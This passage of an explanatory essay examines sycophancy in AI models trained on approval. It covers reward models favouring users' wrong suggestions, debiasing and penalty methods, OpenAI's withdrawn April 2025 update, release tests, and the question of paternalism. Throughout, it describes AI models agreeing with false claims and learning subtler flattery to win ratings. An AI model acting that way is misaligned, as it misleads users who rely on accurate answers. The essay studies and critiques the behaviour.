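All these rules assume that agreement hasn't already inflated the scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly without a hint. When they added a user's wrong suggestion, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. The model with the lowest rate favoured users' correct suggestions 96% of the time. The one with the highest rate, an older model, favoured correct suggestions only 60% of the time, so it hardly distinguished right users from wrong ones.

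The researchers then tried to remove several biases from the reward models by subtracting the direction that represented each one, as in steering. This reduced the biases towards answers of a certain length, in a certain position or without expressions of doubt, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at about 70%. But they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

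Their results for length show that correcting a bias can go too far. Developers had trained several of the newer reward models not to favour long answers, and those models sometimes preferred a short, wrong answer to a long, correct one. Training too hard against agreement could similarly produce an assistant that contradicts users who are right.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had more success with a simpler form of agreement, the phrase "Yes, you are right." The researchers added it to training examples, more often to the answers that annotators had preferred. A small second network predicted from the reward model's internal numbers which answer contained the phrase, and training penalised the reward model when this prediction was easy. In the hardest setting, the researchers then added the phrase to the worse answer in each test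 pair. An ordinary reward model still chose the better answer 79.7% of the time, while the corrected one did so 86.2% of the time. On pairs without the phrase, the correction raised accuracy slightly, from 86.4% to 87.2%.

A fixed phrase is much easier to detect than an assistant accepting a wrong diagnosis without comment. The test also defined the better answer as the one annotators had preferred, so if annotators favour agreement, a reward model can do well by rewarding agreement too.

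Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty from its score when an answer agrees with a user's false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores, M₁ is the average of exp(β × score) over the answers that agree with the user, and M₀ is the same average over the answers that correct the user. Suppose β is 1 and every correction scores 1, while half of the agreeing answers score 0 and half score 2. Both kinds average 1, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.43 because training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which all agree with the user in this example.

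This penalty keeps sycophancy from rising but doesn't reduce it, so a model that accepted 30% of false claims before this stage of training would still accept 30% afterwards. To apply it, the company also has to know which claims are false and recognise agreement when the model only implies it.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. They tested their explanation of the problem and found that public reward models gave higher average scores to agreement than to correction on 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So training on approval can make a model more truthful on some questions and less so on others.

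They also suspect that the bias is strongest when people vote on answers to their own questions, because a voter who already believes something false will reward an answer that repeats it. That would fit the Chatbot Arena votes, which showed the clearest preference for unwarranted agreement. If they are right, a company could reduce the bias by having other people judge the answers, although those judges can also miss a convincing falsehood.

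Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, replaced the single reward with five. They gave small models a question and evidence for one side, and added claims of authority, such as a user saying he is an expert. The models earned rewards for giving the same answer they would give without the pressure, and for changing their answer when the evidence changed. They lost points for hedging or echoing the user's opinion.

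On a separate test in which users suggested wrong answers, sycophancy fell by about 16 percentage points in all five models but was still high, at 53% to 64%. The models also became less likely to validate users or avoid direct disagreement, but no less likely to accept a user's framing of a problem or to side with both parties in a moral dispute. The training mostly compares a model's answer with the one it gives without pressure from the user, so it can reward a model for sticking to an answer that was wrong from the start.

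None of these four studies measured whether users liked the corrected assistants. The best evidence on approval comes from experiments that changed the assistant's instructions instead. Naveed and Fain found that their objective version scored more than half a point lower on satisfaction, on a five-point scale. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03. They also found that people preferred newer models to older ones, but not because the newer ones were more sycophantic. A company that prevented further increases in sycophancy would therefore probably lose little approval. It might lose more if it reduced sycophancy a lot, unless it can avoid the objective version's unpopular manner.

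### Tests that can block a release

A reward model may still miss sycophancy after all these corrections, so companies also need to test the finished assistant. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but they dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. It used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. After withdrawing the update, it promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test looked good.

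It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain the known limitations of smaller updates, as it already did for major launches. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. Volunteers could describe problems that thumbs-up ratings don't capture, but people who sign up to test ChatGPT may not be typical of its users.

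OpenAI's later *GPT-5 system card* lists the drop in sycophancy since GPT-4o among the model's main advances. The October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests of emotional reliance and described work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

These results show improvement over earlier models, but they don't establish what score is bad enough to stop a release. A company needs to set that limit, preferably before it knows how popular the new model is. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide that sycophancy in 8% of answers is fine because the A/B test went well.

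A single sycophancy score isn't enough either. Naveed and Fain's mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of responses, so they would have scored the same on a test of validation alone. But the strong version accepted users' assumptions more often (72% against 59%) and gave up correct answers far more easily. Sycophancy tests should also include users who are right, because otherwise an assistant that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score.

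*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5's system card, raises the possibility that training a model not to flatter in obvious ways teaches it to flatter in ways people don't notice. It accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement for now, but doubts that targeting a particular behaviour will work in the long term. A company can reduce this risk by keeping its release test separate from its training examples and regularly writing new test questions.

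Expert testers are useful because they may notice a problem that nobody has written a test for. They also raise false alarms, so a company has to decide how seriously to take a vague complaint that a model feels wrong. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers complain about 70% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. A complaint then raises the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 28%. That probably isn't enough to cancel the update, but it is enough to justify a delay while the company tests for the suspected fault.

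When testers complain that an update flatters users too much, a good A/B result may make the complaint more worrying. If users like 90% of the updates that flatter them too much but only 60% of the sound ones, a good result raises the chance of a problem from 28% to 37%. OpenAI treated its users' approval as a reason to overrule its testers, but when testers suspect flattery, the company should expect users to approve whether or not the testers are right.

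### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

A serious objection to all of this is that a company decides what is good for users when it gives them a more critical assistant than they would choose. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic assistant after trying two alternatives. They are adults, and they may value being understood more than getting objective advice.

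Many users say they want the truth. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries would instruct an AI to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Friendliness or kindness came next at 23%, while 22% asked for politeness and 18% didn't want the AI to influence their opinions or be biased.

This evidence supports the reply only in part. People wrote a few sentences about what came to mind, and asking for "facts" is easier than hearing that you treated your sister badly. They also meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides, and some wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. A few asked for answers that matched their religion or validated their feelings. An accuracy standard satisfies most of them when the question is about a lease, but not when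 it is about politics.

I think a better reply depends on why users prefer the agreeable assistant. If the tenant prefers it because she believes it reads leases correctly, giving her a more accurate one serves the preference she already has. If she knows it is less accurate and enjoys it anyway, overruling her is paternalistic. The company can find out which is true by showing users the two accuracy figures and seeing whether they change their minds.

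The objection is also weaker when other people are harmed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirmation made people less willing to make amends, and the person waiting for an apology had no say in which assistant those people used.

Training on approval also overrides some users' preferences. If 54.6% prefer a sycophantic assistant and the company gives it to everyone, the other 45.4% get an assistant they didn't choose. With a minimum standard for accuracy, approval can still decide everything about the assistant that doesn't make it less accurate.

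### Letting users choose a personality

One compromise is to let each user pick from several personalities. After the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

The survey responses support letting users choose an AI's manner. About 15% of people mentioned how human an AI should seem. Of those, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. No single personality could please both groups. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that 12% asked for customisation, such as a formal manner for work and a casual one for stories, while about 1% didn't want the AI to adapt to them.

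A menu of personalities works well if they differ only in manner. If the "supportive" one also agrees with users more, users are choosing a level of accuracy without knowing it. The company therefore has to test every personality against the same minimum standard.

Even then, many users will probably never open the menu, so the company still has to choose a default. Others will pick a personality for one purpose and use it for another. A man who chooses a cheerful companion for evening chats may ask it about his blood-pressure tablets without thinking to change the setting.

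The menu also affects the data the company collects. People who choose an agreeable personality are likely to reward agreement, so if the company trains each personality on its own users' votes, the agreeable one may become more agreeable with every update. Its ratings could stay high because users who wanted more criticism would have switched to another personality and stopped voting on this one.
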